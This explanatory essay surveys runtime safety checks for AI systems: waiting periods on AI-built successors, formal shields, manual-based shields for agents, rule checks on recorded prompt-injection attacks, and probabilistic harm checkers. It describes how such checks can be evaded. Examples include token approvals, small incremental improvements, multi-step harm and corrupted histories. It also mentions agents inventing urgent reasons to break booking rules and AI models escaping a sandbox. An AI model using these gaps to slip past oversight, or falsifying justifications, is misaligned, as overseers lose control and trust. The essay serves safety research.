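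The scheme gives developers a good reason to remove one property, because an adviser built on the same model would drop to tier 2. But the number of properties is a rough measure of danger. A narrow program that designed proteins at an expert level would be in tier 1 even if some of those proteins could be used as weapons. Developers would also argue about where "significant" oversight begins, as in the case of the employee who approves 500 payments. If a token approval step counted as significant oversight, a dangerous agent could escape the requirement for proof.

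### A waiting period before AI improves AI

Even if each system stays within its limits, developers may build successors faster than anyone can test them. AI already helps with this work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as their average from 2021 to 2025. Progress does not rise in proportion to the amount of code, but METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

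In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November essay proposed that after training a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer should have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

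The rule is meant to prevent what Amodei calls full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor with no human intervention or understanding. He doesn't think AI can do this yet but says it may be able to soon. He notes that companies have used AI for years to write data filters and speed up calculations on their chips. Banning all such help would stop a lot of routine work, so he wants a limit somewhere between that and allowing full recursive self-improvement.

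Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

At today's pace, the wait delays research by much less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose they work 1.8 times as fast with the old model as without AI, and twice as fast with the new one. In 14 days with the old model, they would do as much work as in 12.6 days with the new one, a delay of 1.4 days. A 90-day wait would delay them by nine days.

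The wait matters more if AI starts building its successors very quickly. If each generation had to wait before working on the next, a 14-day rule would allow at most 26 generations a year, even if training took no time. A 60-day rule would allow at most six, and a 90-day rule four. The delay would give people some time to test each model before it influenced another, although 14 days is very little time to find faults that appear only in long use.

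### Objections to the speed limit

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the 14-day wait is far too weak. He supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six waits would delay this by at most 84 days, and only if AI made no progress during them. At the speeds in the example above, the delay would be little more than eight days. He believes a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do, and he objects that Anthropic will not on its own adopt even Amodei's 60 to 90 days.

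Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He says he would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely, and that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. The Straits Times describes the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of commercial pressure. A law covering every American developer would reduce that pressure but would not bind Chinese developers.

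Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the proposal's premise that careful work can make the risks very small, which he says Amodei asserts without really arguing for it. Anthropic hopes its lead in the field will encourage rivals to copy its safety practices, but Mowshowitz points out that it also encourages them to race. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as he believes, a short wait between models will not make them adequate.

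The rule would also be hard to enforce. Somebody has to decide when a model's capabilities are "significantly greater", and a developer could avoid the threshold by making many small improvements. It is also unclear when the wait should start. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI's statement that its staff used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later ones, so a model may contribute to further development before it is finished. The exemption for safety work leaves another gap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more capable at most jobs.

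Inspectors could check records of which models researchers used and for what. Amodei's wider proposal would help, because it would place outside evaluators inside the companies and let government or licensed testers block a training run. It would also stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. A developer could not satisfy that rule just by letting time pass, which is an advantage over a fixed wait.

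A waiting period could eventually become obsolete because it applies only to the newest model. Once a model that has completed its wait can build a successor without human help, the developer could let it do so while the newer model waits. The wait would still slow each cycle, but people would no longer do the work in between.

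## Shields computed from formal safety rules

A shield checks a system's commands one at a time, whereas caps and waiting periods apply to the whole system, whatever it is doing. A formal shield uses a mathematical safety rule and a model of the environment to compute whether to allow each command, so engineers can prove that it will never allow a dangerous action if certain conditions hold.

The term "shield" comes from hardware design. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) wanted a way to use chips too complex to verify. Their example is a traffic-light controller for a junction between a highway and a farm road. It may consider other junctions, the weather and the time of day, so proving that it always works could be infeasible. But three rules cover most of what could go badly wrong. The two roads must never both have a green light, both must have red when an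 emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a moment before green switches from one road to the other.

Bloem and colleagues attached a small circuit, the shield, to the controller's output. The shield passes the output on unchanged unless that would break a rule, in which case it alters the output as little as possible. Engineers have to verify only the shield, and the controller can still use complicated methods to keep traffic moving.

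*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to systems that learn by trial and reward. These systems normally learn that an action is dangerous by taking it.

### The game behind the shield

The computation starts from a safety rule, which states that something bad must never happen. A system that breaks such a rule does so at a specific moment. "The tank must never run dry" is a safety rule, and so is "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds". "The robot must eventually recharge" is not a safety rule, because however long the robot waits, it could still recharge later.

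Engineers also need an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters to the rule. For a car near a cliff, that might include its speed and distance from the edge but not its destination. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on a tool for building shields, recommends replacing chance events in the model with an opponent's choices when engineers want worst-case guarantees. The shield then has to cope with the worst event the model allows, however unlikely it is.

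A program combines the rule and the abstraction into a game between the system and its environment. The environment makes any move the abstraction allows, and the system responds with an action. The system loses if it ever breaks the rule. The winning region is the set of states from which it can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. A program can find this region by elimination:

1. Start with every state that does not already break the rule.
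2. Remove any state where the environment can leave the system without an action that is sure to lead to another state in the set.
3. Repeat the second step until it removes nothing.

The process must end because the model has a finite number of states. In every state that remains, the system has at least one action that keeps it in the set. The shield allows those actions and blocks all others.

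### A car near a cliff

Alshiekh and colleagues use a car heading for a cliff to explain why the shield has to plan ahead. In a simple numerical version, the car is *d* cells from the edge and has speed *v*. At each step it changes its speed by at most 1, then moves as many cells as its new speed. It goes over the edge when *d* reaches zero.

If the car brakes as hard as it can, it moves *v* − 1 cells, then *v* − 2, and so on until it stops. These add up to *v*(*v* − 1)/2 cells, so a state is safe exactly when *d* is greater than *v*(*v* − 1)/2. At *d* = 6 and *v* = 2, the car has three options:

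| Action | Next state | Cells needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | *d* = 5, *v* = 1 | 0 | Allow |
| Hold speed | *d* = 4, *v* = 2 | 1 | Allow |
| Accelerate | *d* = 3, *v* = 3 | 3 | Block |

After accelerating, the car would be three cells from the edge. Braking would move it two cells and then one more, which would take it over the edge. The shield therefore blocks the acceleration, although nothing bad has happened yet. A check that covered only two steps would have allowed it, since the car would still be on the road after accelerating and braking once.

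The elimination procedure gives the same answer without the formula. Suppose the road has ten cells and the car's top speed is 3, which gives 40 states, one for each combination of distance and speed. The first pass removes the three states in which the car goes over the edge immediately even if it brakes: *d* = 1 at speeds 2 and 3, and *d* = 2 at speed 3. The second pass removes *d* = 3 at speed 3, because braking from there leads to *d* = 1 at speed 2, which the first pass removed. The third pass removes nothing, so the winning region is the remaining 36 states.

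### Listing safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the system chooses an action. A shield that acts before the choice gives the system a list of safe actions to choose from. At *d* = 6 and *v* = 2, the list would be "brake" and "hold speed". A shield that acts after the choice replaces any unsafe action the system proposes.

A list of safe actions lets the system choose the best one, but the system must be able to use the list. A shield that corrects unsafe actions also works with a finished system that nobody can retrain. However, the replacement action may be a poor choice for the task, because the basic version of the shield picks any safe action. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest having the system rank several actions so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

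Removing either kind of shield after training is risky. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained systems to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded systems performed better during training, but in most of the experiments, once the shield was removed, they were less safe than systems trained without one. A system that never crashes gets no experience of the consequences. Penalising the system for each blocked action did not solve the problem.

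### What the proof guarantees

If the system starts in the winning region and every action goes through the shield, it will never break the rule and will always have at least one action available. The proof doesn't depend on how the system chooses its actions, so the guarantee covers misaligned systems as well as those that make mistakes. This is a large advantage over most other checks, but the guarantee holds only under three conditions.

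A shield's safety rule has to be correct. A shield that keeps a car away from a cliff will let it hit a pedestrian if the rule does not cover pedestrians.

The model also has to be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do. It may include more, which makes the shield stricter than necessary. Suppose the engineers modelled a dry road, but the real road is icy and a moving car can slide one extra cell per step. At *d* = 5 and *v* = 2, the shield lets the car hold its speed, because the model predicts that it will reach *d* = 3. On the ice it may reach *d* = 2. Even if it then brakes, it can move one cell, slide another and go over. Alshiekh and colleagues define the game so that the system wins automatically if the environment does something outside the model, so the proof doesn't guarantee safety in that case. A model of OpenAI's sandbox would probably have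 had the same weakness in July, since the flaws that let the company's AI models out were previously unknown.

Finally, the shield needs accurate observations. If a sensor reading fits several states, the shield has to choose an action that is safe in all of them. At *d* = 4, a car can hold its speed if that speed is 2 but must brake if it is 3, so if the reading could mean either, the shield has to make the car brake. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) describes how to compute such shields, but the number of sets of states that the car might be in grows exponentially with the number of states. The 40 states of the short road could form about a trillion sets.

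### Results in simple environments

When these conditions hold, the method works well. For example, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels, moving three pixels per step. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

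They also built a shield for a 100-litre water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The game had 602 states, and the computation took less than a second. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add another 6. The computation derived this limit from the rule and the flow rates.

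These environments are small and well understood. The researchers also tested the method in grid worlds, where their model of the environment was exact. The experiments show that the computation works as proved, but they are much weaker evidence about environments that engineers can describe only roughly.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to danger, even if the chance is one in a billion. In many environments that would leave a system with almost nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, instead calculate the risk of each action, assuming that the system makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield compares this with the lowest risk available in that state. It allows an action if

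δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest available risk),

where the operator sets δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. If three actions have risks of 1%, 1.8% and 5%, it blocks only the third. The safest action always remains available.

They tested this on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots while avoiding ghosts. In the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of training games won from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and in the largest maze, with four ghosts, the system won almost no games with or without the shield. The shield calculated risk over only ten steps, too few to stop several ghosts from gradually surrounding the player.

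Looking further ahead would have required much more computation. One maze had about 10¹² safety-relevant states, far fewer than the full game's 10⁵⁰, but the researchers still had to divide the calculation into many parts. It took about six hours for the largest maze. Könighofer and colleagues reduce the computation by calculating the risks while the system runs, and only for states it could soon reach. Their method suits a robot that can wait at a junction, but it gives no upper limit on how long the calculation might take.

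A shield that limits the risk of each action does not necessarily limit the total. Twenty decisions that each add a 1% chance of disaster bring the total to about 18%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that the standard probabilistic shields therefore guarantee no overall level of safety. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to various states with known probabilities.)

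They also proved that no shield can always keep the total risk within a limit and still leave every sufficiently safe system alone. Suppose a coin toss sends a drone along route A or route B. Each route has a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the operator will accept a crash risk of up to 50%. A drone that would take the shortcut on only one of the routes is within the limit, but a drone that would take it on both always crashes. During a flight along route A, the shield cannot observe what the drone would have done on route B. If the shield allows both shortcuts, it lets through the drone that always crashes, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with a drone that was within the limit.

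This problem does not arise when the acceptable risk is zero, so a classical shield can be both safe and no stricter than it needs to be. For other limits, Heck and colleagues built shields that start out strict and gradually allow more of what a particular system tends to do, as long as the total stays within the limit. In one test, a simulated delivery drone had a 24% chance of crashing without a shield, and the limit was 20%:

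| Shield | Chance of a crash | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% |
| Earlier probabilistic type | 24% | 100% |
| New type, built from past flights | 20% | 65.6% |
| New type, built during use | 16% | 53.8% |

The earlier probabilistic shield blocked nothing and failed to meet the limit. The new shields met it and allowed far more actions than the classical shield. They still need an accurate model of the probabilities, which is harder to get than a list of possible outcomes.

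### Changing the rules during use

Most shields only prevent bad events, so a robot could satisfy them by standing still. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields that also make sure required events eventually happen. These shields work with a system that has already learned its task and assigns a probability to each possible action. The shield rules out unsafe actions and increases the probability of those that bring the required event closer.

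An operator can adjust how strongly the shield steers a system. A factory robot might mostly follow its own plan while its battery is full, then get a much stronger push towards the charging station as the battery runs down. The operator can also add a new rule or respond to a broken motor without retraining the robot. In a demonstration, users added walls and destinations while a simulated robot was moving, and the software recalculated the shield.

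This flexibility would be useful for AI agents, whose permitted tasks change often. But someone could also change the rules badly. The proof applies to whatever rule is in force, so a company would need to control who can edit the rules, just as it controls who can widen an agent's permissions.

### Why computer work is harder to model

Formal shields suit robots and control systems because engineers can often describe the danger with a few measurements. Physics limits how quickly those measurements can change, so engineers can build a cautious model without assuming that anything might happen next.

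An agent working on a computer has no such limits. A repository with 50 branches, each merged or unmerged and backed up or not, has 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible combinations, and a single command can change all 50 branches. Engineers can sometimes avoid considering every combination by checking each branch separately, much as Jansen and colleagues calculated the danger from each ghost separately. That works for a rule such as "never delete an unmerged branch without a backup".

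Shields computed from formal safety rules work less well when the agent writes a program and runs it. The program could do almost anything the agent's permissions allow, so a conservative model would have to treat running it as dangerous, and a shield based on that model would block most programming work. If engineers instead assume that the program is harmless, the model is no longer conservative. Restricting permissions helps, because a model of a locked-down sandbox can leave out many things the program might otherwise do.

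*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) uses a very small model, which represents a tool-using agent's situation as one of 49 states on a 7 × 7 grid. The method takes a few seconds to compute a shield that keeps the risk below 10% and leaves a route to the goal. But somebody still has to decide which of the 49 states a real agent is in after it reads an email, for example, and a grid that small leaves out nearly everything about the email.

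Harm is also hard to define. The repository may not record what a user meant by "clean up old branches" or whether a colleague still needs the work. Engineers therefore have to write a rule about something they can observe, such as whether the user approved deleting each branch. Even if the shield enforces that rule perfectly, the agent can still do harm that the rule does not cover.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for language-model agents, considers runtime monitors the best compromise between practicality and demonstrated improvements in safety. But it finds a similar gap in their guarantees, which cover only one step or a few. An agent could take a series of actions that each pass the monitor and still do damage over the whole task.

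### Turning a manual into a shield

Recent research applies formal rules to language-model agents, mostly in work that already has written procedures. Three of the STARs researchers helped adapt it for this purpose. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) turns a company's manual into a shield. In its example, an agent that books business trips must check the distance before booking, must not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

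MENTOR works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the manual into formal rules. A second model writes test cases, a program checks whether the rules give the expected answers, and a third model helps settle disagreements.
2. Software turns the rules about order into a game and works out which commands are unsafe and which make progress in each state. It keeps separate rules for details such as the class of a ticket.
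3. While the agent works, another language model converts the user's request and the text returned by tools into fixed labels, such as "500 km or more".
4. The shield checks each command against the game and the rules about details. If it blocks one, it gives the agent the relevant rule and suggests a command that would help.

If the agent tries to book a train from Toronto to Chicago, the shield requires it to check the distance first. The distance is 700 km, so the shield allows a flight. It then blocks a business-class ticket, because the user gave no urgent reason, and suggests economy.

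The researchers ran each task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. Under this strict standard, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would pass only 59% of tasks if the runs were independent. The results below are for the version that gives the agent written feedback.

| Agent | Manual | Without shield | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Airline | 34% | 61% |
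| GPT-5.4 mini | Retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Airline | 55% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | Bank | 0% | 76% |

Each manual came with only 44 to 57 tasks, so the smallest improvement could easily be chance. The other improvements are encouraging, especially for the weaker models. MENTOR also did better than three other guards, often because those guards blocked commands without suggesting an alternative and the agents kept trying the same thing, so useful advice after a block may matter nearly as much as the block itself.

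Still, MENTOR does not give the full guarantee of a classical shield, because two of the three conditions now depend on language models. One model writes the rules, and passing the test cases does not prove that the rules match the manual. Another provides the observations and may label a request or a tool's reply incorrectly. The proof covers only the computation that uses these rules and observations. MENTOR also cannot check what an agent tells people, so it does not suit work that involves talking with customers.

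### Formal rules against recorded attacks

It is easier to define what counts as following a manual than what counts as resisting an attacker. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested five general rules on recordings of agents at work. Each rule required approval before a certain kind of risky action, such as deleting something, paying money or sending data outside the organisation.

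On AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks on which CaMeL was tested, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). An agent that stops in almost a third of ordinary jobs would be hard to use, and the researchers consider the rules better suited to choosing runs for human review. The flags did come early enough that a shield could have blocked the final harmful command. A rule flagged something before that command in 52.4% of successful attacks, and flagged the command itself in another 17.7%.

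The false alarms came largely from missing information. AgentDojo gives users no way to approve actions, so its recordings contain no approvals, and the rules flagged every payment or outgoing message of the relevant kind. A simple list of risky words would have given the same results. The formal method can do better when the record contains more of the earlier events. In the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flagged only payments to recipients absent from earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70%. Attackers can sometimes corrupt the history such a rule relies on, although a stricter version withstood the attacks the researchers tried.

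These tests used old recordings, so no agent had the chance to respond to a block. An agent running live might have found a safe way to finish the job, or another way to do the damage.

The rules did much worse on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. Most of the unsafe cases involved private information, false claims or dangerous advice, and the harm was in what the text said. An agent that emails a customer the wrong dose of a medicine may run the same commands in the same order as one that sends the right dose.

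## Checkers that estimate the probability of harm

To catch a wrong dose of medicine, a checker has to predict how the dose will affect the patient. Much of the harm a capable agent could do is similar, because the danger is in a command's consequences rather than its form. Two groups of researchers have proposed shields that predict those consequences and block a command if the chance of harm is too high. One group wants to use a model of the world that people can inspect to prove that a command is safe, or to set a firm upper limit on its risk. The other wants an AI system with no goals of its own to learn how the world works and estimate the risk. Neither group has yet produced a working shield for a general-purpose agent.

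### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that testing cannot justify enough confidence in a system whose failure would be catastrophic. As an example, they say that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got past its precautions within a day of release. They propose that nothing an AI system produces should take effect until a separate verifier has approved it.

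Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to control a drug pump. The check would work like this:

1. The system proposes a new rate for the pump.
2. The world model, a mathematical description of how the patient's body handles the drug, gives the concentrations that could follow. It includes uncertainty about things like the patient's kidneys.
3. The safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. Here, the chance of a toxic concentration in the next 12 hours must be below 1 in 100,000.
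4. The verifier tries to prove that the new rate meets the specification in the world model. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate that anyone can check, and the pump changes its rate.

If the verifier cannot prove that the new rate is safe, the pump does not get it. The rate may still be harmless, since the verifier may have run out of time or the model may have been too vague about this patient. A checker that requires proof will therefore block some safe actions.

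Stopping the pump could kill the patient, so Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup that can bring the situation to a safe state. For the pump, the backup might be a simple program that holds the last certified rate and calls a nurse. They would also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and hand control to the backup if the two diverge.

This proposal has a similar structure to the safety games behind formal shields, but it extends to environments nobody could describe by hand, such as a national economy. AI would help write the models and specifications, and people would audit them. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible methods by how much safety each would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. A standard set of tests is at level 2, and only levels 8 to 10 give the strong guarantees they want. Their scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7,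 and level 2 includes a written policy that an opaque AI system interprets, which is roughly how commercial AI reviewers work.

### Safeguarded AI changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme to build such a checker, which it called a gatekeeper. The programme's founding plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed using frontier models to help experts write the world model and specification, to search for proofs, and to train a version of the AI system that was easier to verify. The programme would then demonstrate the result in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid.

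Dalrymple also hoped the demonstration would convince governments and companies that they could make powerful AI safe in this way within 15 years, and get more than 5% of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. They would then have a reason to agree to use the most powerful systems only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition for the machine-learning part. Dalrymple says in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the skills needed anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress had disproved its working assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available.

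The programme's new director, Ammann, adds in her May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by helping AI agents produce software with proofs that it is correct. This has a good precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood sustained attacks from testers, including on a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing proofs has grown quickly with the size of the software, a problem ARIA hopes AI can solve.

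So far, the programme has funded groundwork. ARIA lists 22 projects on the theory of modelling and proof, though in May a common language for world models was still a goal. A team working on medicine supplies interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of their supply chains. ARIA is also putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in late 2027, and ARIA has not reported a finished gatekeeper.

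A gatekeeper may still be possible. ARIA's reasons for the change concern timing and politics, and Ammann still hopes to certify automated controllers with monitors and backups as the tools mature. But the programme has dropped the demonstration meant to answer the sceptics, so their doubts about cost and feasibility remain untested.

### Scientist AI as a guardrail

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, proposes a checker that learns its own model of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls it Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate probabilities but have no goals. It would estimate the chance that each action an agent proposes causes harm, and block or replace any action whose estimated chance of harm exceeds a threshold. It could also check an agent during training and generate difficult cases to test the agent on.

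Such an estimate can be confidently wrong, because several theories may fit the evidence but disagree about the danger. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the majority can outvote the member who correctly foresees a disaster. Always following the most worried member ensures that the committee never underestimates the danger, but may also prevent it from ever acting.

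Their rule is a compromise. The checker gives each theory a plausibility, the probability that it is true given the data so far. In Bayesian statistics this is the posterior probability, and it is proportional to how plausible the theory was beforehand multiplied by how well it predicted the data. The checker then discards the least plausible theories and allows an action only if

(highest probability of harm under any remaining theory) ≤ *C*,

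where the operator chooses the threshold *C*.

The checker ranks the theories from most to least plausible. It keeps each theory whose plausibility is at least a fraction α, between 0 and 1, of the combined plausibility of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories, which makes the checker more cautious.

### One command and three theories

Suppose an agent wants to delete a remote branch, and harm means that somebody permanently loses work. Three theories fit what the checker knows:

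| Theory | Plausibility | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The branch is abandoned | 70% | 0.1% |
| A colleague may want part of it later | 25% | 1% |
| A colleague is still working on it | 5% | 20% |

With a threshold of 2%, the decision depends on how the checker combines the estimates of the probability of harm. An average weighted by plausibility is 0.7 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.32%, so the checker would allow the deletion.

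For the cautious rule, the checker first calculates each theory's share, which is 70/70, or 100%, for the abandoned-branch theory, 25/95, or about 26%, for the next, and 5/100, or 5%, for the theory that someone is still working there. If α is 0.03, all three theories remain, the worst estimate is 20%, and the checker blocks the command. If α is 0.1, the checker drops the last theory, and the worst remaining estimate is 1%, which is lower than the average. Taking the worst case is therefore not always more cautious than taking the average, because the checker may already have discarded the theory with the highest estimate of harm.

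Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions like this one, on unrelated branches, and the plausibilities are accurate. About 50 of the branches are still in use. With α at 0.03, the checker blocks all 1,000 deletions. It misses no dangerous commands, but it also blocks all 950 whose true risk is below the threshold, a false-block rate of 100%. The averaging rule allows all 1,000, and about 10 people lose work on branches they were still using.

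Adding evidence helps much more than changing the rule. Suppose an activity log shows no recent work on 80% of the 950 low-risk branches, but on only 4% of the 50 that are in use. If the log shows no recent work on a branch, the plausibility of the dangerous theory falls from 5% to about 0.3%, so the cautious checker discards that theory and allows the deletion. If the log shows recent work, the plausibility rises to about 20%, and the checker blocks the command. The false-block rate falls to 20%, and the miss rate is 4%. The averaging rule would now make the same decisions.

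### What the guarantee assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove that the checker has at least a 1 − δ chance of never discarding the true theory if α is less than δ times the plausibility that theory had before any data arrived. As long as the checker keeps the true theory, its risk estimate cannot be too low. If the three theories in the example started out equally plausible, setting α to 0.03 would give at least 90% confidence that the checker will never discard the true one, and setting it to 0.1 would give slightly less than 70%.

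This result holds even when observations depend on one another, which is useful because an agent's actions affect what it observes next. If the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, the checker can use a simpler rule: multiply each theory's plausibility by the probability of harm it predicts, then use the predicted probability from the theory with the highest product. With enough data, that estimate is at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not give a general figure for how much data is enough.

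Both results assume that the true theory is on the checker's list with a starting plausibility above zero, and that the checker calculates plausibilities exactly. Neither assumption is realistic for a system that acts in the open world. Exact calculation is usually far too slow, so a neural network would have to approximate it, and the proofs do not yet account for the network's errors. Nobody knows the true theory's starting plausibility, which is likely to be smaller when the list is longer. A smaller starting plausibility requires a lower α for the same confidence.

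### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game. On each turn, an agent chose one of ten actions with different average rewards, which depended on ten hidden on-off settings. The agent learned about the settings from the rewards it received. Any reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game, so seeking high rewards conflicted with safety. A game lasted at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each version of the checker.

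At low thresholds, a checker that averaged across theories prevented every explosion. With a very small α, the cautious checker rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the averaging checker, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The simpler rule assumes independent data, which did not hold in this game, and it was about as restrictive as the cautious rule with a small α.

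The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule is better than averaging. The guarantee is also demanding. Ten hidden settings give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, equally plausible theories at the start, so 90% confidence requires α to be below about 0.0001. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In the experiment, small values of α left the agent with almost nothing to do, and an open world would have far more than 1,024 theories. Bengio and colleagues list how to limit this overcaution as their first open question, and suggest that a mentor could show the agent safe ways to act.

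### LawZero's argument for an honest predictor

Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's immediate aim is to build a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

A guardrail with its own goals could approve actions that served them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) argues that LawZero's training method makes this very unlikely. The predictor learns to treat "someone claimed X" and "X is true" as different statements, so it can learn from what people write without adopting their goals. Its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers, only for how well its theories explain the data. To cause serious harm, it would have to coordinate dishonest answers across many questions. Training does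 not encourage this, and it penalises the inaccurate probabilities that such coordination would require.

The argument rests on stated assumptions, and the paper proposes experiments to test them. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger systems built on top of the predictor. The exclusion of honest mistakes matters for a shield because a single wrong estimate can let a dangerous command through. The announcement gives no miss rate or false-block rate. Later in July, LawZero (2026) received computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA to train and evaluate the main components at scale.

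Attaching the decision rule to an ordinary language model would not be an adequate substitute, because the model's probabilities may be inconsistent. In the example of the three theories, a checker that gives those plausibilities and risks should also answer 1.32% when asked directly for the chance of harm. If it answers 0.5%, its decision depends on how the question is phrased. *Latent Coherence* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models broke even simpler rules, such as that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 100%. LawZero's training penalises such inconsistencies.

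### Dangers missing from the model

Like the formal shield, a verifier cannot detect dangers that its model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include an estimate of its own unreliability. If it has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan with a proof of safety has at least a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, chance of staying safe for 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to 37%. This makes the weakness explicit, but somebody still has to estimate the 0.1%, which is hard to do for dangers that nobody has thought of.

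They also argue that an AI system can carry out a complicated plan to harm people only if the world is predictable enough to plan in, and that people should then be able to build a model accurate enough to stop it. That seems right in principle, but the dangerous system may have the model years before its overseers do, and in a form they cannot read. Finally, they reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them.

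A checker that considers many theories depends less on any one of them. But if none of the theories is true, then as independent data accumulates, the checker will favor the ones that best predict what it observes. Those may predict ordinary events very well and still be wrong about a rare disaster. Bengio and colleagues would like to replace complete theories with partial ones, similar to the cautious stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong, but they have not yet derived a bound for this approach.

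### Whether anyone can define harm

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable system optimises for it. They recommend starting with tasks where harm is easier to define, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. For harder cases, the checker could use several definitions at once, and AI could look for situations where two of them conflict. They rightly add that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. However, a mistaken definition does more damage when a proof leads people to stop looking for problems.

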